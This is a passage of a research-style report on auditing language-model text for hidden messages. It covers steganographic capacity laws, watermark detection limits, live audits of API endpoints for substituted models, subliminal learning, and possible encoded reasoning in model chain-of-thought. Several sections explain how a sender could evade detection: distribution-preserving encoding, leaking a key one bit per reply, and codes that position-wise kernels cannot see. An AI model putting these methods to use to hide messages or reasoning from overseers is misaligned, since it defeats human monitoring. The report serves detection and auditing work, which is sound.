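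The sender also needs a long key. If the payload may occupy any m of n positions in any order, the sender and receiver have to share more secret bits than the payload contains. Ker proved that the key has to grow at least in proportion to the payload for the law to hold. With a much shorter key, an accurate detector exists even for some payloads that grow more slowly than √n, although the theorem doesn't bound the detector's running time.

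The experimental evidence comes from images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three methods of hiding data in digital images against four detectors, across many image and payload sizes, and found close agreement with the law. Vlasov (2019), in an undergraduate project at Oxford, repeated the experiments on two large sets of images with newer hiding and detection methods, and the law still held. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, distinguishes the theorem from the rule of thumb that the capacity of imperfect hiding scales with the square root of the space available, and considers the rule a robust guide.

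An auditor usually has many replies rather than one long text. Ker reports that under mild conditions the law also holds for a payload spread over many images, with the total payload growing as the square root of the number of images. The sender then has to decide how to divide the payload among the images. The auditor has to combine the evidence from them, and in 2010 Ker knew of no good general method for doing so.

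*Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) reports an exception to the square root law when the sender uses a trained detector to decide which images should carry most of the payload. For sets of up to 16,000 images, the payload that kept the risk of detection constant grew roughly as n^0.85. At that rate, 16,000 images can hold about 3,700 times as much as one image, compared with about 126 times under the square root law. The paper attributes the difference to images whose detector score hardly changed however much data they concealed.

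The theorem covers every possible detector, but this result concerns only one, so a better detector might respond to those images. Dworetzky and Fridrich also found that the sender's advantage generally shrinks when the warden's detector differs from the sender's, regardless of which detector is better. An auditor who relies on a trained classifier for text could face the same problem if some passages barely affect the classifier's score, and would then have reason to keep the classifier private.

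The law also assumes that the warden knows the innocent distribution exactly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studies a sender whose signal reaches both the receiver and the warden through noise. The length of the message the sender can hide grows as √n when everyone knows the noise levels, but can grow in proportion to n when the warden knows only a range for the noise level.

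The same reasoning applies to a set of tokens that honest sampling picks about half the time. Suppose the auditor knows only that the honest share is between 49% and 51%, with every value in that range equally likely. A sender who disturbs 0.1% of tokens raises the share by 0.05 percentage points, which is one fortieth of the width of the range. Even with unlimited text, the auditor's power can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. If the auditor knew the honest share exactly, 10.8 million tokens would be enough. The differences between the two honest engines in the previous section suggest that the exact share will often be hard to get.

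### Senders who leave the distribution unchanged

The square root law does not apply if Q equals P, as with the divided greetings in the first section. The divergence is then zero, so no number of samples helps the auditor detect the message. Ker notes that in this case the amount a sender can hide grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, state that perfect security is achievable only if the sender knows the distribution of innocent material. Nobody knows this distribution exactly for photographs, so all practical methods of hiding data in images are imperfect. Ker also questions how anyone could establish that a real system was perfect. The sender cannot confirm it by testing samples, for the same reasons that an auditor cannot rule out a very small difference.

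Perfect security against a warden with unlimited computing power also tends to require very long shared secrets. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) therefore required only that no efficient test can tell text with a hidden message from ordinary text. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) begin their fuller version with a US Department of Defense guide that recommends limiting the capacity of covert channels that are too expensive to remove, and auditing systems to detect their use. They ask whether such auditing is feasible.

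In their definition, the warden lacks only the key. The warden knows the hiding method and the history of the conversation, can draw innocent texts at will, and can even look up their exact probabilities. The warden also chooses the messages. A source then returns either texts that hide those messages or innocent texts of the same length, and the warden has to say which. The method is secure if, for every efficient warden, the probability of answering "hidden" is almost the same in both cases. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods exist for any sufficiently unpredictable source of text that the sender can sample, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

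Under this definition, the two distributions may differ greatly. With a 128-bit key, a warden with unlimited computing power could try each of the 3.4 × 10^38 keys and check whether any decodes the text to the chosen message. Trying them all at a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years. Extra samples therefore help an auditor with a real computer no more than they would against a perfectly secure method.

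### How far the exception applies to language models

Someone hiding a message in a photograph doesn't know the exact distribution of photographs, but anyone who runs a language model can read its next-token probabilities. According to *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026), existing provably secure methods match the model's distribution. The paper addresses cases in which the receiver fails to recover the message, and acknowledges that solving this problem also makes covert misuse more practical.

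The match is exact in theory, but computers round their numbers, and the same paper cites work on detecting such methods from the traces this rounding leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding prevents a sender from ever choosing certain very unlikely tokens, and that honest sampling would pick one of them once in a million tokens on average. Honest text of 3 million tokens would contain at least one with 95% probability, so finding none would be suspicious. The auditor needs logit access to identify these tokens, and the sender could defeat the test by using more precise arithmetic.

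Matching a model's distribution protects a sender only if the auditor expects text from that model. If the sender is supposed to be a human writer, the auditor should compare the output with human text, and it may stand out as machine-written whether or not it hides anything. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) points out that even fluent text can be detectable.

The exception probably applies less well when the sender is the model itself. Software that controls the sampling can read the probabilities and work with them exactly. A model that has learned to signal through its word choice changes its own probabilities, and the reference is the distribution of what it would have written without a secret. To leave the overall distribution unchanged, its choices would have to average out exactly to the reference probabilities over all possible secrets. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such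 precision unless it penalises detectable differences. If the choices don't average out exactly, the divergence is positive, and an auditor with a good reference can detect it with enough samples.

Someone who uses a model through a text-only service knows less about the distribution of its text than someone who runs it. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) studies senders who can draw innocent texts but know nothing else about the distribution except a lower limit on how unpredictable it is. Such a sender cannot safely compose a text, because the source might never produce it. The sender has to choose among texts already drawn, and a random draw fits w hidden bits with probability 1/2^w.

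Dedić and colleagues prove that if each text carries w bits, a secure and reliable method of this kind has to draw at least c·2^w texts for each one it sends. The constant c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as security and reliability approach 100%. Sending 10 bits per text therefore takes at least 188 draws per text, and sending 20 bits takes at least about 193,000. Their own methods need 2^w draws, about five times the minimum. They conclude that any large improvement has to come from knowledge of the distribution, which next-token probabilities provide.

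This bound limits how much one text can carry but barely limits the total. At 2^w draws per text, a sender could transmit a 128-bit key in 128 texts, one bit in each, with about 256 draws in all. Putting the whole key into a single text would take more than 10^37 draws. A provider that counts how many replies each customer requests would notice a sender who puts many bits into each text, but could easily overlook one who sends a bit at a time. An auditor who wants to rule out small leaks should therefore assume that even a customer with no access to probabilities can leave the text's distribution effectively unchanged.

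Such an auditor needs evidence beyond the distribution of the text. For example, the auditor could measure how a signal affects its receiver's decisions, or rerun the sampling from recorded seeds.

### Detectors that hold the key

A watermark is a signal that a provider adds to a model's text so it can recognise the text later with a secret key. Research on watermarks shows how much of the auditor's difficulty comes from not having such a key. Some watermarks leave the distribution of the text unchanged. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, note that a detector without any information linked to the output could not distinguish such text from independent text with the same distribution.

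A detector with the key can reconstruct the random numbers used to choose each token. The tokens depend on these numbers in watermarked text but not in text from any other source, so the joint distribution of numbers and tokens differs between the two, even though the distribution of tokens alone does not. The divergence per token is the mutual information between the number and the token, which cannot exceed the token's entropy, h, so the divergence over n tokens is at most n·h.

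Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, turns this into a minimum number of tokens. To keep the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss each at most δ, any detector needs at least ln(1/(4δ))/h tokens, with h in nats. For error rates of 5%, that is 1.61/h. Huang and colleagues proved that if the next-token distribution is the same at every position, the number of tokens the best watermark needs grows as (1/h) ln(1/h). Earlier analyses guaranteed detection only after about 1/h² tokens.

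| Entropy per token (nats) | Minimum for 5% error rates | (1/h) ln(1/h) | 1/h² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 23 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 461 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 6,908 | 1,000,000 |

The last two columns leave out constants and the dependence on the error rates, which multiplies the third column by ln(1/α) + ln(1/β), or about 6 when both error rates are 5%. The logarithm appears because a token with low entropy nearly always takes its most likely value, which provides almost no evidence. At an entropy of 0.01 nats, a less likely token may appear only once in several hundred tokens, and detection requires a few of them. If the model always picks the most likely token, the entropy is zero and no watermark of this kind can work.

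Huang and colleagues compared how many tokens it takes to detect different watermarks on Llama2-7B-chat, a small open-weight model, with a false positive rate below 2%. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, their method needed 15 tokens on average, while three earlier methods that preserve the distribution needed 93, 222 and 386. At temperature 0.3, which makes the text much more predictable, their method needed about 60 tokens and the best of the earlier three needed 890. The other two failed to mark more than half of the texts. The comparison gives the new method an advantage because its detector had access to the model and the prompt, and the earlier methods are designed to survive some editing of the text.

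Knowing the model can help a detector almost as much as knowing the key. Lattimore considers text in which most tokens are fully determined and a fraction β are like fair coin flips. A detector that weights all tokens equally needs about 1/β² tokens, apart from logarithmic factors, while one that can identify the uncertain tokens needs about 1/β. For β = 1%, that is 10,000 tokens versus 100. A rough copy of the model is enough to identify the uncertain tokens. Lattimore's new detector is close to optimal in theory but did slightly worse on real language than the simpler one it was meant to replace, so the formulas are a better guide to how the required number of tokens grows than to the exact count.

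Even a detector with the key cannot easily show that a text has no watermark. Lattimore's detector returns either "watermarked" or "unknown", because the signal can be arbitrarily weak when the text is predictable. It could rule out a watermark only if the text were known to have at least a certain amount of randomness.

An auditor who suspects a particular method but does not have the key could, in principle, test every possible key. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, the auditor has to divide that rate by the number of keys and test each key at the resulting lower rate, but the number of tokens needed grows only logarithmically as the rate per key shrinks. By Huang and colleagues' formula, testing a million keys takes about 3.3 times as many tokens as testing one, and testing all 2^128 keys takes about 16 times as many. A few thousand tokens of ordinary text could therefore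 contain enough evidence to identify a 128-bit key, but no computer could search all the keys.

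## Experiments and live audits that test whether a served model has changed

Customers of language-model services have a commercial reason to compare outputs with a reference. Many companies sell access to the same openly published models, and a company can cut its costs by quietly running a cheaper version. One common method is quantization, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits. Since 2024, researchers have built tests for such changes and tried several on commercial services. These tests look for changed models rather than hidden messages, but an auditor who compares a service with a reference distribution faces the same statistical task, so the tests' query counts show how many samples the comparison takes in practice.

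### Comparing replies position by position

The usual starting point is the 2024 test by Gao and colleagues. The auditor collects equal numbers of replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. The estimate is the average similarity of two replies from the service, plus the average similarity of two replies from the trusted copy, minus twice the average similarity of one reply from each. If the two sources are the same, the expected estimate is zero. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the trusted copy and records how large the estimate gets by chance.

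The simplest kernel scores identical replies as 1 and all other pairs as 0. When replies are long, usually no two match, so the total is zero whatever the service is running. Gao and colleagues tried this kernel on 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, with 250 replies from each source. It detected 4-bit, 8-bit and watermarked versions of a model 4% or 5% of the time. On programming prompts, where replies probably repeat more often, it detected the 4-bit version 77% of the time.

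The Hamming kernel instead counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Two replies that differ as a whole still share some tokens, so every pair contributes evidence. On the same Wikipedia prompts, the test's power rose to between 79% and 100%. Across five models and all the planted changes, its median power was 77.4% with an average of 10 replies to each of 25 prompts. Results for individual models varied widely:

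| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The false positive rate for these models was between 4% and 6%, so the test could not distinguish the 8-bit version of Gemma from the original. It also had little power to detect 16-bit weights when the reference used 32 bits. That power rose slowly with more samples, while other tests that did worse on every other change eventually reached full power on this one.

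Larger changes were easier to find. The test usually detected fine-tuning (further training) after 42 steps, even when the new training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it detected switches between some pairs of Llama models only about 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, the team audited 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. An honest company might use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so the team flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, eight of them run by Amazon Bedrock or Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. By the MMD measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the weights Meta had released as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

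Accepting two references made the test more lenient. Of the planted changes, the watermark is the closest to a hidden message, because it favours certain tokens according to a secret rule. Under the rules of the live audit, the test detected it in 0% to 30% of trials on Wikipedia prompts, depending on the model. On longer programming replies, it detected the watermark in the two smaller models 40% and 85% of the time. An endpoint that passed could therefore have been watermarking its text. More queries would help. With a single reference, increasing the replies per prompt from 10 to 50 raised the test's power to detect a watermark in Llama-3 8B from 62% to 100%, and an audit of that size would still have cost under $5.

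### Ranking each reply against the reference

Sending the same prompt ten times is conspicuous, and a dishonest provider could answer such requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt only once and take the prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Their test has five steps:

1. Send 100 prompts to the service and collect one reply of up to 30 tokens to each.
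2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score every reply by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the token that the trusted copy considers most likely.
4. Find the percentile of the service's score among the 100 trusted scores for the same prompt, breaking ties at random.
5. Check whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

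The auditor sends only 100 queries to the service but has to generate 10,000 replies locally and needs logit access to the trusted copy. This limits the test to models with published weights.

Zhu and colleagues altered models by quantizing them, adding hidden system prompts that told them to ignore their safety rules, fine-tuning them on 500 examples, or replacing them completely. For each change, they varied the altered model's share of replies from 0% to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. A test that detected every substitution above a 40% share and none below it would score 0.6. A test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The table compares their test with MMD, both at 100 queries.

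| Planted change | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden system prompts | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Neither the rank-based test nor MMD reliably detected 8-bit weights, and two of the rank-based test's scores were at chance level. The rank-based test did better than MMD on fine-tuned models, detecting changes within the first pass through the training data.

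The team then tested four live endpoints at three providers. The rank-based test flagged both Llama endpoints, with power of 96% and 99%, and MMD flagged them too. In every trial, MMD also flagged a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, because a missing space at the start of each reply moved every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%. Even when the same model ran on two types of graphics processor, the rank-based test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and MMD in 8% to 14%, although both were set to a 5% false-positive rate.

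### Prompts with tied answers

An auditor may want to check a service every hour, which makes even a few hundred queries per check expensive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduce this to 15 queries with one-token answers in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method compares an endpoint with its own past outputs, so it needs no copy of the model. It can therefore reveal a change, but not whether the service was honest to begin with.

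The method depends on temperature, the number that divides a model's scores for candidate tokens before they are converted to probabilities. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a difference that takes a very large sample to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough. Chauvin and colleagues generalize this to small changes in a model's weights. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit if two or more tokens tie for the highest score, but falls to zero if only one token has the highest score.

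Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should be extremely rare. To find them, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. Later checks take three samples from each of five prompts and average the total variation distances from the reference. Several prompts are needed because a prompt with two evenly tied answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If the samples are independent, all five prompts do this in only about one in a thousand checks.

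The researchers altered nine small open-weight models with fine-tuning, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and random noise. They scored each detection method by the chance that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is random guessing. Their method scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. A temperature-zero version of the MMD test scored 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. Their method still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

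The team searched 131 live endpoints for tied prompts and found at least one on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts. Trying 2,000 prompts and including models that must reason before answering raised the share to 78%. The method cannot be used on the remaining endpoints unless a longer search or a higher temperature turns up suitable prompts. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the team could not see the first token.

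They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Two others may correspond to a DeepSeek update that Together announced around the same time. Without a record of what the other providers did, nobody can say how many of the rest were real or how many changes the method missed. The detection rule required at least four days of stable results on each side of a change, so it would have missed one that lasted a day or two.

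### Resold access

Many customers reach models through relays, services that pass requests on to other companies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describes a test for these services. The auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of items, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models have characteristic preferences even when asked to choose at random, so the frequencies of their answers act as a fingerprint. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the 250 answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. A chi-squared test measures the difference on each question. The method combines the five results so that a very unusual result on one question can trigger an alarm.

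Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with one as the claimed model and one supplying the answers. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. With only 50 queries, 97.8% of decisions were correct for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. These averages are a poor measure of false alarms, because only one in 16 cases was an honest service. Accuracy could be 99.5% even if 8% of audits of honest services ended in an alarm.

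The test raised many false alarms when a service ran the right model with different settings. The team tried 26 variations, such as adding a neutral system prompt or changing the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under every minor variation, but other models often failed under some of them. Under moderate variations, such as asking for JSON output, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. An auditor therefore can't tell from an alarm alone whether the service substituted another model or just added an instruction.

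All the answers in these experiments came from official services or the researchers' own machines, and the team did not audit a live relay. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. It reports widespread differences from the official versions and, at some endpoints, evidence consistent with false claims about which model they served.

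Choosing a fair reference remains difficult. *KBF* (2026), which evaluates another fingerprinting test on 16 commercial endpoints, fixes the provider and turns off automatic rerouting while it collects reference answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that comparing a service with a single reference fails to distinguish substitution from legitimate choices about how to run a model. It requires a test to keep false alarms at or below 10% for every honest provider in the evaluation, and to do so in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. This standard is stricter than a 5% false positive rate against one copy of the model.

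### When only some replies change

A provider can make detection harder by using the altered model for only some requests. If the altered model answers a fraction q of requests, most of these tests need about 1/q² times as many queries, for the same reason as in the square root law for hidden messages. A change that takes 100 queries to detect when it affects every reply would take about 10,000 when it affects one reply in ten. For the rank-based test, this scaling follows from Zhu and colleagues' result that the sample size is inversely proportional to a squared difference between distributions.

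This weakness lowers their averaged scores. The rank-based test scored 0.392 for 4-bit Gemma, which is what a test would get if it detected the substitution only when more than about 60% of replies were affected. Hidden system prompts change replies so much that the corresponding threshold is between 10% and 14%.

Partial changes also happen by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If a fault affected that share of requests and always produced the same one of two otherwise equally likely answers, the split would move from 50:50 to 58:42, a shift that an auditor could not reliably detect with 15 queries.

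An auditor who has fingerprints of the likely substitutes can directly estimate the fraction of requests sent to a substitute by finding the mixture of two models that best fits the answers. Miao and colleagues simulated this by resampling stored answers. When half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 queries and 3 points with 1,000. In the simulation, the relay treated the auditor's questions like any others. A relay that recognised the five questions could send them all to the genuine model, and the estimate would be close to zero.

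### Why a few hundred queries can be enough

The worst-case bounds for comparing whole 50-token replies require more samples than anyone could collect, but Gao and colleagues often needed only 250 replies. The bounds must cover sources that differ only in which long replies they favour, with no pattern that a simpler measurement could detect. Quantization or fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses at every step, so it tends to shift the probabilities of many tokens, and the Hamming kernel adds up those shifts.

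For example, suppose the probability of the most likely token falls from 60% to 50% at every position. With 10 replies from each source, the expected change in the test statistic at one position is only about 0.15 times its random variation, which is too small to detect. But 25 prompts with 50-token replies provide 1,250 positions. When the statistic is summed over positions, the expected change grows in proportion to their number and the random variation only in proportion to the square root of their number, so the total expected change is about five times the random variation. Tokens within a reply are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller.

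The other tests also replace whole replies with something simpler. Zhu and colleagues reduce each reply to one number. Miao and colleagues restrict the model to a short list of answers, which keeps even the worst-case number of samples modest. Chauvin and colleagues also select the prompts on which a small change has the largest effect. These tests cannot detect changes that don't affect what they measure, just as 16-bit weights barely affect what the Hamming kernel measures.

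### What the results mean for hidden messages

Most of the changes that triggered alarms on live services, such as a missing space and an announced upgrade, had no obvious connection to hidden messages. A change can even leave less room for a message by lowering the entropy of the text. Gao and colleagues' samples from Perplexity suggest that its version of Llama-3 8B produced less varied text than the original. An auditor who gets an alarm still has to find out what changed and whether the outputs depend on a secret.

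Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is unchanged. A test based on the Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it misses changes in how tokens are combined. Suppose an honest model begins its replies with "Sure" or "Certainly" and ends them with "Thanks" or "Cheers", each chosen by an independent fair coin flip. A sender signals 0 with "Sure" and "Thanks" or "Certainly" and "Cheers", and 1 with either of the other two pairs, picking evenly between the two pairs for each bit. If 90% of the bits are 0, the total variation distance from the honest model is 0.4, and an auditor who counted the pairs would soon notice. But each word still appears half the time, so the expected Hamming discrepancy is zero and the test can't detect the change, however many samples the auditor takes.

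Gao and colleagues also describe kernels that respond to every possible difference, including one that compares all the substrings of two replies. These would eventually detect the pairs, but they usually need many more samples to detect ordinary changes. The tests that rely on one-word answers never examine long replies, where a sender has the most room, so they would miss a model that answers every question about numbers and colours normally but hides information in its essays.

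An audit's results also depend on which changes it treats as innocent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes to temperature and other sampling settings from its audit because they bring a reseller no extra profit when customers pay by the token. That is reasonable for catching fraud, but someone who hides messages may do it by controlling how the service samples tokens. If the sender balances the choices as in the earlier example of the sixteen greetings, the distribution of replies does not change, and even a test whose kernel responds to every difference between distributions cannot detect the messages.

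## Experiments on hidden signals and encoded reasoning in model text

The researchers who audited live services for changed models could rarely confirm what had set off an alarm. Those who study hidden messages usually plant the signal themselves, so they know what a detector should find. They can also compare each text with a version that lacks the signal, which an auditor usually can't do.

### A planted code and a perplexity score

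A hidden message may force unusual word choices, which would make the text harder for a language model to predict. Perplexity, the standard measure of this difficulty, is 2 raised to the power of the text's average code length in bits per token. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, tested whether a perplexity-based score called Binoculars could pick out encoded text. Other researchers designed Binoculars to recognise machine-written text. It is the logarithm of a text's perplexity under one model, divided by a baseline calculated from the predictions of two related models.

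Shportko took 300 passages of one to six sentences from a science-fiction novel. A language model rewrote every sentence to hint at one of eight colours, which hides 3 bits per sentence, and a separate model identified the intended colour 95.7% of the time. Another model then paraphrased the encoded passages. The encoded passages scored 1.649 on average and the paraphrases 1.338. A paired t-test comparing each passage with its own paraphrase gave t = 5.11, with a p-value below one in a million.

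That p-value is small largely because there were 300 pairs. Dividing 5.11 by √300 gives an effect size of about 0.3, so the average difference within a pair is only 0.3 times the standard deviation of those differences. In 37% of the pairs, the encoded passage did not score higher than its paraphrase. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small at the 5% level, a researcher needs (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.295², or about 90 pairs.

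An auditor doesn't have a clean version of each suspect text, but can compare the suspect texts with a separate collection of clean ones. Variation between passages then adds to the noise. With the standard deviations in Shportko's data, 1.23 for encoded passages and 0.73 for paraphrases, the auditor would need about 170 texts of each kind. This figure is rough because the formula assumes that scores are close to normally distributed, and one encoded passage scored 14.6. The clean texts also have to match the suspect ones in subject and style, or the test will detect those differences instead of a hidden message.

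The paraphrases are an imperfect substitute for clean text. The decoding model still identified the colour in 54.8% of the paraphrased sentences, compared with 12.5% by chance, so much of the message survived. Paraphrasing might also lower the score of any text, even text that hides nothing. Scoring the original sentences and their paraphrases would have separated the two effects.

Other codes are much easier to detect. Shportko reports an effect size of 2.23 for a cruder code, and about five encoded and five clean texts would be enough to detect an effect that large.

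Shportko also offers a theorem that would make some increase unavoidable. According to the theorem, rewriting a text to carry a message, without changing its meaning, raises the text's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints it) by roughly the complexity of the message. The proof assumes both that the meaning determines each version of the text, up to a constant number of bits, and that the message is independent of the meaning. But anyone who knows the code can read the message off the encoded version, so the first assumption implies that the meaning determines the message too. The two assumptions can therefore hold together only for trivial messages. The sixteen greetings from the first section are a counterexample to the theorem, since hiding a message in them does not make the text less predictable.

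### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that isn't a plain list, then train a "student", which is a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. The lists carry information about the teacher's instructions even if nobody intended a message, so an auditor faces the same statistical problem as with a deliberate one.

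van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to preferences for actors and politicians. In their most extreme example, a Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies after training on answers from an ordinary teacher. After training on 10,000 answers from a teacher told to love him, it named him in about 78%.

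Using a dataset of 30,000 number lists, the team trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher told to love pandas from those of a control. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they concluded that the two distributions were not meaningfully separable. That is true of a single list, but an auditor may have thousands. If the classifier's scores are roughly normal, 0.53 corresponds to a shift of about 0.11 standard deviations per list. An auditor who averages the scores, and knows the expected average for an ordinary teacher, would need about 950 lists for error rates of 5%. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent and that the 0.53 was measured on lists the classifier had not been trained on.

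Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, searched whole collections of answers for such a shift. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with 16 traits (eight rare animals and eight emotions) and six formats that contain no words, such as numbers, punctuation and short lines of code. For each combination, they compared a teacher that had the trait with a neutral one:

1. Collect two halves of 12,288 answers each from both teachers.
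2. In one half, look for a character that the trait teacher writes too often at a particular position, such as an 8 as the second digit.
3. Check that the same excess appears in the other half.
4. Keep the result only if the difference is at least three standard errors and also exceeds a noise floor, which comes from comparing neutral prompts with one another.

The noise floor matters because even two neutral prompts differed in 8 to 40 characters and positions without it. With it, 24 runs using only neutral prompts produced no false alarms, but that is too few runs to rule out a false positive rate of up to 12%. Teachers whose trait came from a prompt over-represented at least one character in 84 of 96 cases for Qwen and 47 of 96 for Llama.

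The search needs so many answers because the noise floor is small. In one of Kim and Choi's examples with numbers, it was 0.5 percentage points. If a digit normally appears 10% of the time, an auditor needs about 65,000 digits from each teacher to measure a 0.5-point difference with a standard error one third of that, which is more than five digits from each of 12,288 answers.

Even with that many answers, an auditor can miss a trait. When Kim and Choi trained the trait into the teacher instead of putting it in the prompt, they found no over-represented character in any of 144 cases. But the trait was still there, and when they banned the symbols that a format normally uses, such as every digit in a list of numbers, many of these teachers began writing the name of the animal or emotion.

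Removing a detected feature also does not remove the signal. In 102 of the 131 cases where a prompted teacher overused some character, banning that character produced a new excess elsewhere. The size of the visible difference also poorly predicted what a student would learn. The widest ban left the character frequencies of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher 81% as different as before, but reduced the trait passed to the student to a quarter of its earlier level. When the researchers equalised the average size of the two teachers' numbers, students learned as much as before.

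In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose a reason why inspecting the text reveals so little. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The student's shift in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 for a Gemma model and 1.3 for a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. They infer that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal. This would explain why teacher and student have to start from the same weights, which play much the same role as a secret key.

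An auditor who has the original model can therefore do better than studying the lists by acting as the receiver, training a copy of the model on them and asking it about its preferences. Hadley and Gultepe also found a trace without training a student. They biased some teachers by adding a fixed vector to the teachers' internal activations, then calculated how training on the resulting lists would adjust the original model. The average adjustment correlated with that vector.

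Neither method can clear a dataset for every model or every trait. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, the effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, so an auditor who tested with Ministral could have passed data that changes Qwen. The effect also reversed for some preferences. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that favored them.

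### Odd wording in real reasoning

Researchers can build a reference distribution for lists of numbers by running the same model with a neutral prompt, but the search for a reference for reasoning text is circular, as the first section explained. Anwar and colleagues add that normal reasoning differs so much between models and training methods that a reference taken from one model may not suit another.

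Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 whose wording is so unusual that they cannot tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoding. They also cite two 2025 studies, one by Schoen and colleagues and one by Jose, that found non-standard language in the reasoning of leading models. But strange wording may be a harmless by-product of training, and a well-hidden message would look ordinary. Counting odd words or asking another model whether a text looks suspicious therefore cannot establish whether the text contains a hidden message.

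When Anwar and colleagues wrote in March 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. Its method trains one copy of a base model on the reasoning of a more heavily trained model and another copy on paraphrases of that reasoning. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, the exact wording may have carried something useful. But the same difference can appear without a code if the paraphrases drop a legitimate step. The test can also miss a code that doesn't depend on exact wording, because paraphrasing can preserve it, or one that the base model fails to learn from the examples it gets.

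### The steganographic gap

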